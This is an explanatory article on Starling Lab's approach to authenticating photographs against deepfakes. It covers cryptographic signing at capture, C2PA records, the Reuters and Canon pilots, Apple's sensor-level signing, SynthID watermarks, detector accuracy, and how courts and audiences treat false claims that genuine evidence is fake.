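# Starling Lab and content provenance as a response to generative AI and deepfakes

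## Starling Lab and how it authenticates a photograph

Content provenance is the record of where a digital photograph, video or document came from, who made it and how it changed afterwards. It matters more now that generative AI can produce realistic pictures of events that never happened, and people who know this can dismiss real pictures as fake. Many companies and researchers look for traces of AI in files that are already in circulation. Starling Lab, a research centre at Stanford University and the University of Southern California (USC), instead builds tools that seal a genuine photograph as the photographer takes it, so that anyone who sees the file later can check whether it has changed.

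### The lab and its funders

Stanford's Department of Electrical Engineering and the USC Shoah Foundation, which keeps video testimony from survivors of genocide, began the research programme in October 2018. They formally launched the lab, with its own staff, in June 2021, according to Starling Lab's *About Us* page. Jonathan Dotan was the founding director, and Basile Simon is now director.

The idea grew out of work on data storage. In an interview for VentureBeat's *Project Starling uses technology to preserve authenticity of Capitol riot images* (2021), Dotan recalled working with the foundation on a virtual-reality film about a concentration camp and asking where it kept its data. The foundation used three data centres, which Dotan thought too few. The group spent about two years on safer ways to store the archive and realised that the same chain of protection could begin at the camera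 lens.

Part of the lab's money comes from the makers of technology that it uses. Stanford and USC support it, as do Protocol Labs, which created the Filecoin storage network, and the Filecoin Foundation for the Decentralized Web, through a multi-year research agreement. The lab stores photographs on Filecoin, and Filecoin (2021) promoted the lab's first big photo archive as a use of its network on the day the archive came out. In a January 2026 dispatch, Starling Lab (2026) accurately described itself as "not a company selling products", but its founding director, Dotan, also founded and runs EQTY Lab, which sells tools for checking and governing AI systems. A speaker biography for the RAISE Summit lists both posts. One EQTY product writes its records to Hedera, a public ledger that Starling Lab used in its work with Reuters.

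None of this undermines the cryptography, which outsiders can check for themselves. But it means the lab's use of Filecoin, or of half a dozen ledgers at once, is weak evidence that authenticating a photograph requires them.

### The case for signing originals

The lab claims that signed photographs help people tell real images from synthetic ones, weaken false denials, and make evidence easier to defend.

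The claim about synthetic images rests on their volume. Starling Lab's home page has a counter of 15 billion AI images in 18 months, while a press report gives 1.5 billion. The 15 billion figure comes from an August 2023 estimate, Everypixel's *People Are Creating an Average of 34 Million Images Per Day*, which put the total at more than 15 billion: about 916 million images from DALL-E 2, 964 million from Midjourney, 1 billion from Adobe Firefly and 12.59 billion from models built on Stable Diffusion. The press report's figure is therefore a mistake, perhaps a confusion with the 1.5 years that MarketingProfs mentioned in its summary of the estimate.

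The 15 billion figure is less certain than a counter makes it look. Only one of its four parts, the Firefly number, is a company's own total. Everypixel got the DALL-E 2 figure by multiplying 2 million images a day by 15 months. It estimated most of the Stable Diffusion share, over 11 billion images, by applying Midjourney's usage trends to models on three public repositories. Everypixel also had to correct its original comparison with the history of photography. The figure is adequate as an order of magnitude for mid-2023, but it is now more than three years old.

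Starling Lab responds to deepfakes by authenticating real images instead of trying to detect fake ones. Adam Rose, a senior fellow at the lab, argues in an essay for Poynter (2026), a journalism institute, that nobody will win an arms race with deepfakes, because fraudsters keep pace with detection firms and bad actors strip out the labels and hidden watermarks that AI companies add. He concludes, "Instead of trying to label AI, we must label what's real." One of his examples is a photograph of Nicolás Maduro in handcuffs that Donald Trump posted online. Journalists were unsure whether it was real, and the New York Times found that AI detection tools were of little help. A signed original would have settled whether a particular camera had recorded the picture, but only if someone on the scene had used a camera that signs its files and had released the file.

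Rose thinks the opposite error, disbelieving real evidence, is the greater long-term danger. After federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, video surfaced of an earlier encounter between Pretti and federal officers, and many commenters insisted it was AI-generated. The advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence this way is called the liar's dividend.

Dotan's own example is older than generative AI. On 20 January 2017, Reuters published a pair of photographs comparing the crowd at Trump's inauguration with the crowd at Barack Obama's in 2009. The White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, suggested that news outlets had framed such images to make the crowd look small, and Trump's supporters claimed that the two pictures came from different points in the ceremony. Dotan and Phillips write in *The Dangerous Rise of "Alternative" Facts* that if Reuters had sealed the images,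 the information attached to them could perhaps have answered many of these questions. A signed time would address the claim about timing but not the complaint about framing. Reuters had already explained, to no effect, that its photographer climbed 897 steps of the Washington Monument to match the 2009 viewpoint. Dotan and Phillips concede that their tools may not stop attacks of this kind.

A National Park Service photographer cropped empty space out of pictures of Trump's inauguration after Trump asked for new ones. The public learned of this only in 2018, when The Guardian obtained documents from an inspector general. A public edit log would have shown the crop at once. Dotan told VentureBeat that the approach is "definitely not a silver bullet" and described it as a way of "lowering uncertainty". Dotan added that what people do with the information is a matter of civics.

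Courts ask for a chain of custody, the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it, and Rose wants the same for any image that might sway a court or the public. Starling Lab's *Starling Framework* presents signed records as preparation for "self-authenticating evidence", which a court can accept as genuine without a witness to introduce it. Even without a change in court rules, an editor or lawyer who has a complete log is better placed than one who has only the picture.

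The lab's statements differ on what missing provenance data implies. Rose expects that once such data becomes the norm, its absence "will warn audiences to be skeptical". Starling Lab's *Authenticity by Design* cautions that an item without it may still be authentic. This caution is the sounder position as long as most cameras in use do not sign their photographs. An earlier Starling Lab text, *Image authentication*, relays a warning from the human rights organisation WITNESS that the problems start when the technology "becomes an obligation, not a choice", because it can then unmask vulnerable photographers or exclude people.

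### Hashes, signatures and C2PA

A hash is a short code that a mathematical function computes from a file. Any change to the file, however small, gives a different code. SHA-256, a widely used function, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba and "Hello" into 64 that begin 185f8db3. Nobody can rebuild a photograph from its hash, so a photographer can publish the hash today and keep the picture private for years. Rose mentions in Poynter that people were printing hashes in New York Times classified ads by 1995, which put them on public record on a known date.

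By itself a hash does not stop a forger, who can alter the picture and compute a fresh one. A digital signature closes that gap. The camera holds a secret key, *sk*, and anyone can obtain the matching public key, *pk*. Three operations follow:

- The camera computes *h* = H(pixels, metadata), where the metadata include the time and place.
- The camera computes the signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *h*) and attaches it to the file.
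- Anyone who receives the file computes *h′* = H(pixels, metadata) afresh and runs Verify(*pk*, *h′*, *s*).

Suppose the camera records a street at 10:02 and someone changes the recorded time to 14:02. The pixels are unchanged, but the hash also covers the time, so *h′* differs from *h* and the check fails. The forger cannot create a new valid signature without *sk*. A successful check shows that a device with that key signed exactly these pixels and this metadata, but the scene could still have been staged.

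News agencies, however, seldom publish the exact file that left the camera. An editor crops it, corrects the exposure and writes a caption, and each of these legitimate changes alters the hash. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains an open standard for recording such changes. Software that follows the standard attaches a manifest to the file, which is a signed set of statements about where the file came from and what each tool did to it. Later edits add further entries. These records are presented to readers as Content Credentials. The lab advised C2PA and its sister group, the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative, from early on and helped write the standard, so when it praises C2PA it is partly judging its own work.

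### Capture, store, verify

The lab sorts its methods into three steps. Capture means hashing and signing a file as close as possible to the moment of creation. Store means keeping copies in several independent places and registering the hash on a public ledger, a shared database such as a blockchain whose past entries are very hard to alter. Verify means recording checks and edits so that outsiders can judge the file for themselves. All three steps depend on the root of trust, the first point at which the system makes a cryptographic guarantee. If someone tampers with the image before that point, the hashes and signatures will protect the tampered version. The lab therefore wants to put the root of trust in the camera's hardware, ideally in the sensor.

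78 Days, which the lab and Reuters released in February 2021, applied the three steps to about 250 Reuters photographs of the American presidential transition, from the November 2020 election to the inauguration in January. Authentication began at different stages for different pictures. On inauguration day, the Reuters photographer Brendan McDermid used an HTC Exodus 1 phone with an app that hashed each image together with its sensor data and signed the hash in the phone's secure hardware. For the daily archive, according to Starling Lab's *Three challenges of our digital age*, the Reuters photo editor Kevin Coombs took pictures from the newswire each evening and registered them. Registering a picture this way can reveal changes made after that evening, but not changes made between the moment it was taken and its arrival on the newswire. The lab also cautioned that it had studied whether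 the systems worked together but had not run penetration tests on the hand-offs between them.

Most professional news photographers want a dedicated camera, so the lab also tried pairing a Canon over Wi-Fi with a phone, which received the camera's pictures and signed them. A later case study by Simon, in *Reuters and Canon Deploy Verifiable Photo Newswire*, attributes this arrangement to 78 Days. According to the lab's 2021 account, however, 78 Days used only phone cameras because time ran short, and the Canon pairing belonged to a March 2020 trial with Reuters. Journalists later paired Canon cameras with an HTC phone, for instance in December 2022 for Starling Lab's *Authenticating Election Coverage in Hong Kong*.

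Tethering the camera to a phone was awkward in the field. Simon reports that congested networks interfered with the connection, that the camera could not upload anything while tethered, and that the system handled only single shots. The design also had a weakness in principle, because the root of trust was in the phone rather than the camera, and the signature covered whatever the phone received over the wireless connection.

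### One photograph from Ukraine to the reader

Canon, Reuters and the lab spent three years developing a camera that signs photographs itself. In March and April 2023, the Reuters photographer Violeta Santos Moura took one of their six prototypes, a Canon EOS R3, to the front lines in eastern Ukraine.

When Moura pressed the shutter, the camera computed a single hash from the pixels and the metadata and signed it with a secret key that Canon had programmed into that one device at the factory. It appended the signature to the end of the JPEG data, then wrote the file to the memory card. The signature ties the picture to a time, a place and a device before anyone can handle the file. The key sat in the firmware, the camera's built-in software. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* describes a stronger design in which a secure chip holds the key and nobody can extract or copy it.

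The camera sent the file over Wi-Fi straight to a server running Fotoware, the system the Reuters picture desk uses to store and edit its photographs. The file's arrival triggered a message to the lab's server, which fetched a copy and checked the signature against the camera's public key. A valid signature meant that the file came from a known camera and had not changed on the way.

The lab's server then encrypted the original and stored it on distributed networks, including Filecoin and Storj, which spread data over many independent computers. Investigators can compare later versions with this untouched original. Encryption matters in a war because the metadata can reveal where a photographer stood.

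The server also registered the photograph on several ledgers, including Bitcoin (through a service called OpenTimestamps) and Avalanche. Each entry shows that the file existed by the time of the entry, though not when Moura took the picture. This evidence doesn't depend on the camera's clock or Reuters' word. One sound ledger would be enough to provide it, and the others are backups in case that one fails.

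The editors then worked in FotoWeb, a part of Fotoware that kept no earlier versions of a file. The lab added triggers so that each change to a caption or an image produced a record in a private database, a matching entry on the Hedera ledger and a new line in the photograph's C2PA manifest. Reuters could keep the details of its editing private, while the public entry would expose any later attempt to rewrite the log. This step makes the rest of the process useful to a news agency, because the published file will almost never match the camera's hash, and without a log readers cannot tell a crop from a forgery.

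The published JPEG contained a C2PA record of its time, date, location and ledger registration. Thomson Reuters' *Reuters new proof of concept employs authentication system* (2023) explained that visitors to the project's website could click an icon to inspect the record, and that news customers could compare the picture's hash with the value on the ledger. According to Reuters' *Preserving trust in photojournalism through authentication technology*, the two values should match wherever a reader finds the picture, and if they differ, the picture has changed since Reuters published it. The change is not necessarily deceptive, because a website that compresses the image also changes the hash.

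### What broke

One failure came from FotoWeb, ordinary newsroom software that automatically copied an incoming photograph's metadata into another format and added a new timestamp. The photograph's hash changed and its C2PA record no longer matched the file, even though no editor had touched the picture. The lab created a separate metadata area for its own data, and Fotoware developed a procedure that sent the altered file back through the lab's system for a new signature. This worked, but the camera's signature covers only the original, so readers have to rely on the lab's server and the Reuters log for any later changes.

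Other faults were smaller. Simon reports that Photoshop could not insert a C2PA record and export its log of changes at the same time, and that Adobe had to help fix a C2PA checking site that misread large integers. DragonGlass, a public tool for working with Hedera, stopped working without warning, and the engineers had to switch quickly to alternatives. People need working software to read a ledger entry, even one that may last indefinitely. The camera, like the phone tether before it, could sign only single shots, not bursts or video. Video would require the camera to hash and sign much larger files.

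Simon calls the pipeline "seamless", but Reuters reported that signing took up processing time on the camera, which made it harder for Moura to get the best pictures under the pressure of a conflict zone. Signing also had a "significant" effect on delivery speed. The agency wrote that reducing the delay to a level breaking-news customers would accept would take much more effort than the pilot allowed for.

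Because of the risks of documenting a war, the partners published only two photographs with their provenance records. These show that a photograph can be signed in the camera at the front and that a linked record can follow it through a working picture desk to publication. They don't show whether such records make readers more likely to believe a picture, and the partners reported no test of this. In *Authenticated Change Tracking*, Starling Lab says it still wants to better understand what provenance markers mean to readers.

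The camera side has moved fastest since then. By 2025 Simon could cite Sony and Leica cameras and Google's Pixel 10 phone with signing built in. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, reports that in September 2026 Apple announced the iPhone 18 Pro, whose Reference Image feature signs the pixel data at capture. Sam Gregory writes that his organisation, WITNESS, was "too early" when it began building its own tools for trustworthy capture about fifteen years before the announcement and raised the idea with Apple around 2016.

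## Signed capture compared with watermarks and detectors

Apple's Reference Image puts signed capture into an ordinary phone. Several AI companies instead add a watermark, a hidden signal that software can later recognise, to the pictures their models make. A detector estimates from a file's content whether AI made or altered it, so it requires neither a signature from the camera nor a watermark from the AI company.

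| Method | What someone checks | A positive result | A negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed capture | A file and its signature | The file has not changed since a particular device or service signed it | A failed check usually means the file changed, perhaps harmlessly. A missing signature means little today |
| Watermark | Any file, with a tool that reads that watermark | A participating AI model made or edited at least part of the file | No participating model made it, or the mark did not survive |
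| Detector | Any file | The content resembles AI output | The content does not resemble the AI output that the detector learned from |

### How Apple signs a photograph

Reference Image is an optional mode on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Earlier signing cameras sign a picture only after software has processed it, which leaves a gap for tampering. Apple (2026) addressed this by moving the root of trust into the sensor:

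1. The phone restarts the sensor in a strict mode in which the sensor's own firmware cannot alter the pixels.
2. The sensor signs the raw pixels with a secret key that it generated on the factory line and never releases.
3. The phone's security chip signs the few details that come from outside the sensor, such as the zoom setting.
4. The phone stores the signed bundle as a "digital negative".
5. If the photographer chooses to "develop" the negative, the phone sends it to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, servers designed so that even Apple cannot see the data. They check the signatures, do the minimum processing needed to make the picture viewable and sign the result.

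Two timestamps establish when the photograph was taken. The phone collects a signed timestamp from Apple about every 15 minutes and includes the latest one in the negative, which shows that the photograph was taken after that time. A second timestamp, collected after the exposure, shows that the photograph was taken before it. The ledger entries in the Reuters pilot supplied only this later limit. A phone that is offline for six hours can still take a reference image, but the two limits will then be at least six hours apart.

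Apple also departs from C2PA in how it handles edits. It keeps no chain of edit records because, it argues, such a chain can fail at any link without the viewer noticing. The photographer gets an ordinary photograph, which anyone can edit, and a reference image that shows what the sensor recorded. Gregory reports that users can switch between the two on the phone and that Apple promises the same for other companies' photo viewers. A user can see at once that someone has removed a person from the picture, but not who did it or why. The Reuters edit log would have recorded both.

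Apple can revoke a single photograph, or every photograph from one sensor, if it finds fraud. A private AI model helps find fraud by scoring whether the raw data have the physical characteristics of Apple's sensors. Apple's signed capture therefore includes a detector, whose results are uncertain, although the signature check itself either passes or fails.

All reference images carry the same Apple signature, so that outsiders cannot link two pictures to one phone. The security writer Bruce Schneier at first got this wrong, writing in *Apple's Verified Photography System* (2026) that the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone. A commenter pointed out that Apple's paper says the opposite. Apple keeps a private record of which sensor took each photograph, because it needs one to revoke a sensor's pictures. Another commenter worried that someone could deliberately compromise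 a journalist's phone to make Apple invalidate genuine evidence. Viewers have to trust Apple to revoke fraudulent pictures and leave real ones alone.

### What a valid signature leaves open

The sensor signs whatever light reaches it. If someone displays an AI-generated picture on a good screen and photographs it, the photo's signature is still valid. Developers raised this objection soon after Apple published the design, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Gregory notes that specialist capture apps have checked for photographed screens for some time, and that Apple's paper does not specify whether its fraud analysis does the same.

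A signature can't show that a scene was unstaged or that a caption is true. The *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, distinguishes authentication, which establishes where an item came from, from verification, which checks whether it depicts what people claim. A genuine, signed photograph of a flooded street passes authentication even if its caption names the wrong city.

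Hashes and ledgers prove less than a camera's signature. Anyone can hash an AI-generated image and register it on Bitcoin as easily as a photograph. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that C2PA lets a signer add statements about a file's origin retroactively, and that trust in the content then depends on trust in the signer. A reader who sees a Content Credentials icon therefore needs to know whether a camera, an editor or a website signed the record.

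Keys and cameras can fail as well. In 2025 Adam Horshack showed that a flaw in Nikon's Z6 III camera let it sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, the document used to authenticate its key. Months later, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, checked the image with two approved C2PA tools. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid and the other reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA makes revocation checks optional, partly to protect privacy.

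The same team found other weaknesses in versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the C2PA specifications:

- Someone can replace the trusted timestamp on a file without the tools noticing.
- Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts the location in a part of the file that the signature does not cover, so that people can remove it for privacy. The researchers changed the location, and an approved tool displayed the false one without a warning.
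- An image from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file had not changed.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. They found problems in the rules for using the underlying cryptography, but no fault in the cryptography itself. Stricter rules could fix most of these problems. Version 2.3 and the Pixel include some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4 addressed none of the team's remaining concerns. A newsroom can avoid some of the problems by checking each picture against its own cameras' keys when it arrives, as the lab's server did for Reuters, but the public has to use the general-purpose tools.

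### Records that disappear on the way

Many signed files lose their provenance records before anyone can check them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes among the causes. It describes a C2PA record as evidence when present and "silent when absent".

In October 2025, for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora that carried Content Credentials identifying it as AI-generated. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real. The test covered only one AI video and no camera photographs, but a camera's C2PA record is stored in the same kind of metadata and can be lost in the same ways.

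### SynthID

A watermark lasts longer because it is part of the image. Google's SynthID makes imperceptible changes to content as a model generates it, in a pattern that software can later detect. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, a user can upload an image, video or audio clip to the Gemini chatbot and ask whether Google's AI created or altered it.

In spring 2026, Google announced that people had used its tools to make more than 100 billion AI images and videos, according to Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026). That is over six times Everypixel's August 2023 estimate of 15 billion images for all the main generators.

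Other companies have joined Google in using SynthID. OpenAI began adding it to its images in May 2026, alongside C2PA metadata. Google opened its detector worldwide on 7 October, and *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reported that it would cover Apple's models "soon". *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* (Voss, 2026) also names Nvidia and reports over a million requests a day. *SynthID* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es, adds the Korean company Kakao.

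In its July 2026 test, Ars Technica found Google's SynthID watermark hard to break. A French account, *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, reports that it held up particularly well against edits and compression. After Senator Mitch McConnell went into hospital in June 2026, a fabricated image of him spread through screenshots and reposts across several platforms. The watermark was still readable and exposed the hoax, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. A C2PA record would probably not have survived the first screenshot. Rose's objection that bad actors strip out hidden watermarks is therefore weaker against SynthID than against metadata, although one magazine test and one hoax do not rule out the possibility that a determined attacker could remove the watermark.

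The tools that read the mark have been less dependable than the mark itself:

- In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini three times about a doctored picture of a crying woman that the White House had posted. The chatbot first reported signs of Google's AI tools, then called the picture authentic, and finally answered that Google's AI had not made it.
- Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini kept returning the result for the first file in a chat when the user uploaded further files. Google said on 16 July that it had fixed this.
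- In October Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool.

Even a correct positive result does not prove deception, because a small AI edit to a real photograph can leave a watermark. According to Voss, the detector can help by identifying which regions of a partly edited image carry the watermark.

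A negative result is much weaker evidence. As the Australian research centre ADM+S explains, the tool looks for a watermark and cannot recognise AI content in general. Most open-source models do not add SynthID watermarks, and people can run them on their own computers. If marked models made 60% of all fakes, the tool read every mark and no real picture carried one, a missing mark would multiply the odds of fakery (the ratio of fake to real images) by 0.4. But people who intend to deceive can choose an unmarked model. If only 10% of their fakes carried a mark, the multiplier would be 0.9, and a missing mark would offer hardly any reassurance.

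Ziv (2026) warns in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, an opinion piece for Time, that people may place false confidence in whatever these tools appear to clear. Gemini gave this kind of mistaken reassurance in its second answer to The Intercept, which called a doctored picture authentic.

### Detectors

Unlike the other two methods, a detector can be used on files with no signature or watermark. It learns statistical differences between real and synthetic media from examples and uses them to score new files. It is weaker against new generators, because their fakes differ from the examples.

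*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested existing detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated online in 2024. The measure was "area under the curve", which is 1 for a detector that separates real from fake perfectly and 0.5 for one that guesses. Compared with older benchmarks, open-source detectors' scores fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, to near the level of guessing. Commercial detectors and models retrained on the new material did better, but did not match human forensic analysts.

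These results partly support Rose's view that detection is an unwinnable arms race. Detectors fell behind, but retraining recovered some of the loss, so a well-maintained detector is still useful. Both the fakes and the detectors have changed since 2024, so the exact figures will not hold for current systems.

Even a detector far better than these gives many false alarms when fakes are rare. Take 10,000 images, of which 100 are fake, and a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real images:

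- It flags 95 of the 100 fakes.
- It also flags 5% of the 9,900 real images, which is 495.
- Of the 590 flagged images, only 95 are fake, or 16%.

An editor who treats every flagged image as fake will be wrong about five out of six of them. Only 5 of the 9,410 images that the detector passes are fake, but that is mostly because fakes were rare to begin with.

If half of the 10,000 images are fake, the same detector flags 4,750 fakes and 250 real images, so 95% of its flags are correct. Detectors are therefore more useful to a journalist who already has a reason to doubt a picture than to a platform that scans everything. False alarms matter to Starling Lab because each one gives someone a technical-looking reason to dismiss a real photograph.

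### Would a missing signature be a warning?

Whether Rose is right that missing provenance data will one day serve as a warning depends on how many real photographs carry signatures.

Assume that no fake ever carries a valid capture signature, which is generous to Rose given the Nikon flaw and the possibility of photographing a screen. Let *s* be the share of real photographs that reach the viewer with a valid signature. Every fake lacks a signature, and so does a share 1 − *s* of the real photographs. A missing signature therefore multiplies the odds of fakery by

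1 / (1 − *s*)

If *s* is 2%, the multiplier is 1 / 0.98, or about 1.02, and the viewer has learned almost nothing. If *s* is 90%, the multiplier is 10, which is substantial, but the result still depends on the earlier odds. In the example of 10,000 images with 100 fakes, 990 real photographs would still lack a signature, so only 9% of the unsigned images would be fake. About 99% of the real photographs would need signatures for an unsigned image to be as likely fake as real.

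Platforms make this harder still by removing records, because *s* includes only photographs that arrive with their signatures intact. Suppose 90% of real photographs start with a signature and platforms remove nine out of ten of those signatures. Then *s* is 9% and the multiplier falls from 10 to 1.1. More signing cameras would do little to make Rose's prediction come true unless platforms also kept the records.

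The prediction is more plausible inside a closed system. If an agency gives all its staff signing cameras and sends their files straight to its own server, *s* is close to 100%, and an unsigned picture attributed to a staff photographer is immediately suspect. For a bystander's video from an old phone, *s* is zero, so the missing signature is no evidence that the video is fake.

### Using them together

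Suppose a stranger sends a newsroom a photograph of an explosion through a messaging app, and the file has no provenance record. An editor can first look for a watermark. A confirmed SynthID mark shows that a model that applies this watermark made or edited some part of the image, and the marked regions may show whether the explosion itself is synthetic. If the editor finds no mark, a high score from an AI-image detector justifies checking the picture further but not rejecting it.

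The most useful next step is to ask the sender for the original. If the phone signed it, the signature can establish that the file is what the camera recorded, and Apple's two timestamps can narrow down when it was recorded. None of the three methods can establish where the explosion happened or whether the picture shows what the sender claims, so the editor still has to compare landmarks, find other witnesses and talk to the photographer.

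If a photograph carries both a camera's signed record and an AI watermark, someone may have edited it with AI after capture, or one of the checks may be wrong. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats such a conflict as a reason to investigate. It also proposes using watermarks to point to signed records stored elsewhere. A watermark holds little information but survives copying, so a viewer could use it to recover the fuller signed record after a platform has removed the record from the file.

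## The liar's dividend and disputes over evidence

The photograph of the explosion could pass all these checks, and the people responsible for the explosion could still call the image AI-generated. In a 2019 article, the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". Warnings about deepfakes can increase it by making false denials more believable.

Courts already hear such denials. In *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario case, the court faced claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports that the court accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but rejected the claims because nothing supported them.

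The consequences can be worse outside a courtroom. In late 2018 the office of Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, released a video of him, partly to counter rumours that he was ill. The opposition dismissed it as a deepfake, and an attempted military coup followed. In *Deepfakes in the Dock*, Vazquez Llorente (2024) writes that the video was probably not a deepfake, although experts never unanimously agreed.

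### Politicians who call true scandals fake

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether such denials work. They ran five online survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which a politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. The four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, were neither in office nor running for it.

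In two of the experiments, some participants watched a video of the remarks and others read a text version. Participants then saw either no response from the politician or one of two denials written by the researchers. One denial appealed to uncertainty, suggesting that it is hard to know what is true when so much is fake. The other rallied supporters by blaming political opponents. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

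The table gives the change in support compared with no response, in standard deviations. Political psychologists consider 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| Denial | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | +0.19 | +0.24 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Rallying | +0.15 | +0.21 | No significant change | +0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, about 44% of people who read about the scandal opposed the politician when there was no response, compared with 32% to 34% after a denial. Claiming the story was fake also won more support than apologising. In another experiment, fact-checking eliminated the gain.

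These results support Starling Lab's premise that false denials benefit the people who make them, but the denials worked best against text, which a camera cannot sign. They mostly failed against video, even though it carried no signature. Part of this difference may come from the wording, because the politicians called the video a deepfake but only denied the written story.

The video results may also be out of date. The share of participants who had not heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments, and Schiff and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why rallying worked against video in 2022. Another is that the second experiment came just after the midterm elections, when party loyalties were strong. If greater awareness was the cause, video has probably become easier to deny since then, and signatures would be more useful.

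The denials did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal, even when they increased support for the politician. Some participants seem to have wanted a reason to stay loyal, whether or not they thought the story was false. A signature can prove that a recording is unaltered, but these people may not have doubted the recording.

### What people make of provenance labels

A signed photograph can weaken a false denial only if viewers understand its label. In *Examining the impact of provenance-enabled media on trust and accuracy perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed social media posts with provenance information to 595 people in the United States and Britain. The information often lowered trust in deceptive media, particularly when it showed that an image was a composite. But when the provenance record was incomplete or invalid, some participants disbelieved honest media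 because they confused the credibility of the record with that of the picture.

This is a practical problem for the lab because records often break for innocent reasons, as one did in the Reuters pilot. A reader who saw the resulting error might have concluded the picture was fake.

Labels can also affect how people judge items without them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews research on the "implied truth effect", in which people find posts without warnings more credible when other posts carry them, even after the researchers explain the labelling policy. Rose's proposal to label what is real could have the reverse effect, making genuine but unlabelled pictures less credible, though the research on warnings does not test this directly.

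Labelling AI content has a similar drawback. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI labels reduced trust in headlines, even true ones, because participants assumed that AI had written the whole article.

Schiff's team found that false denials can work, and Feng's team found that provenance information can change what people believe. Each finding supports part of the lab's case. Neither team tested whether people are more likely to believe a signed image than an unsigned one when a politician calls it fake, which the lab would need to show.

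### How a US court authenticates a video

The judge decides whether a disputed video is admissible, meaning whether the court will consider it at all. If the video is admitted, the jury, or the judge in a trial without one, decides its weight, meaning how far to believe it.

The test for authenticity is easy to pass. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. Suppose a bystander's phone video shows a police officer striking a man. The man's lawyer could authenticate it in several ways:

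- The bystander, or someone else who was there, testifies that the video shows what they saw.
- The file's metadata match the time, place and phone, and details in the picture fit the location.
- Records of the chain of custody show who received the file, where they stored it and whether its hash stayed the same.

One of these may be enough. Rule 902 also allows a qualified person to certify in writing that an electronic copy matches the original, usually by comparing hashes, so nobody has to testify about the copying.

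A signature would strengthen the metadata and the chain of custody. It could show that the file had not changed since the phone signed it, even if the bystander had died or left the country. It would also rebut a claim that the police or the man's lawyer had edited the video. But since a credible eyewitness is usually enough for admission, the signature would matter more to how much weight the jury gives the video. It would not show what happened before the recording began.

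Judges can also limit the liar's dividend directly. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, cites *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021). A defence lawyer in that case told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and the court reversed the judgment the defendant had won. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court approved a judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case.

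### Do the rules need to change?

In May 2026 the committee decided that an amendment on deepfakes was not warranted, "at least for now", because courts had seen so few. It is keeping a draft, Rule 901(c), in reserve. Under the draft, a party who claims that AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If the challenger met that standard, the party offering the item would have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not authentic.

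The second step would make signatures considerably more useful. Eyewitness testimony would not ordinarily meet the higher standard, because a witness can mistake a good fake for the real thing. A valid camera signature and a complete custody log would give a lawyer much stronger evidence.

The committee relied partly on a survey that the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, sent to federal judges in January 2026. The survey received 931 responses, a rate of 45%, and about 98% of respondents had never encountered a deepfake challenge. Of the 15 who had, five thought rule changes should be considered.

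Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, thinks the existing rules are enough. Her reasons appear in Starling Lab's *This Isn’t Our First Rodeo* (2026), a summary of a talk to the lab's students. Courts have dealt with photographic forgery since the double-exposed images of the 1860s. Lawyers risk their licences if they knowingly present false evidence, and Pfefferkorn knows of none who has knowingly tried to introduce a deepfake. A few people without lawyers have tried, and judges rejected their evidence under the existing rules. Judges who want to be stricter can let a witness authenticate a video only if the witness was at the scene, as a minority of courts already do.

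Pfefferkorn agrees with the lab that the liar's dividend is real. Parties do dismiss damaging evidence as a possible deepfake, but judges have not accepted the argument. This is good evidence that courts can handle unsupported denials. It is less relevant to Rose's wider worry, because outside court no judge tells people to ignore baseless claims.

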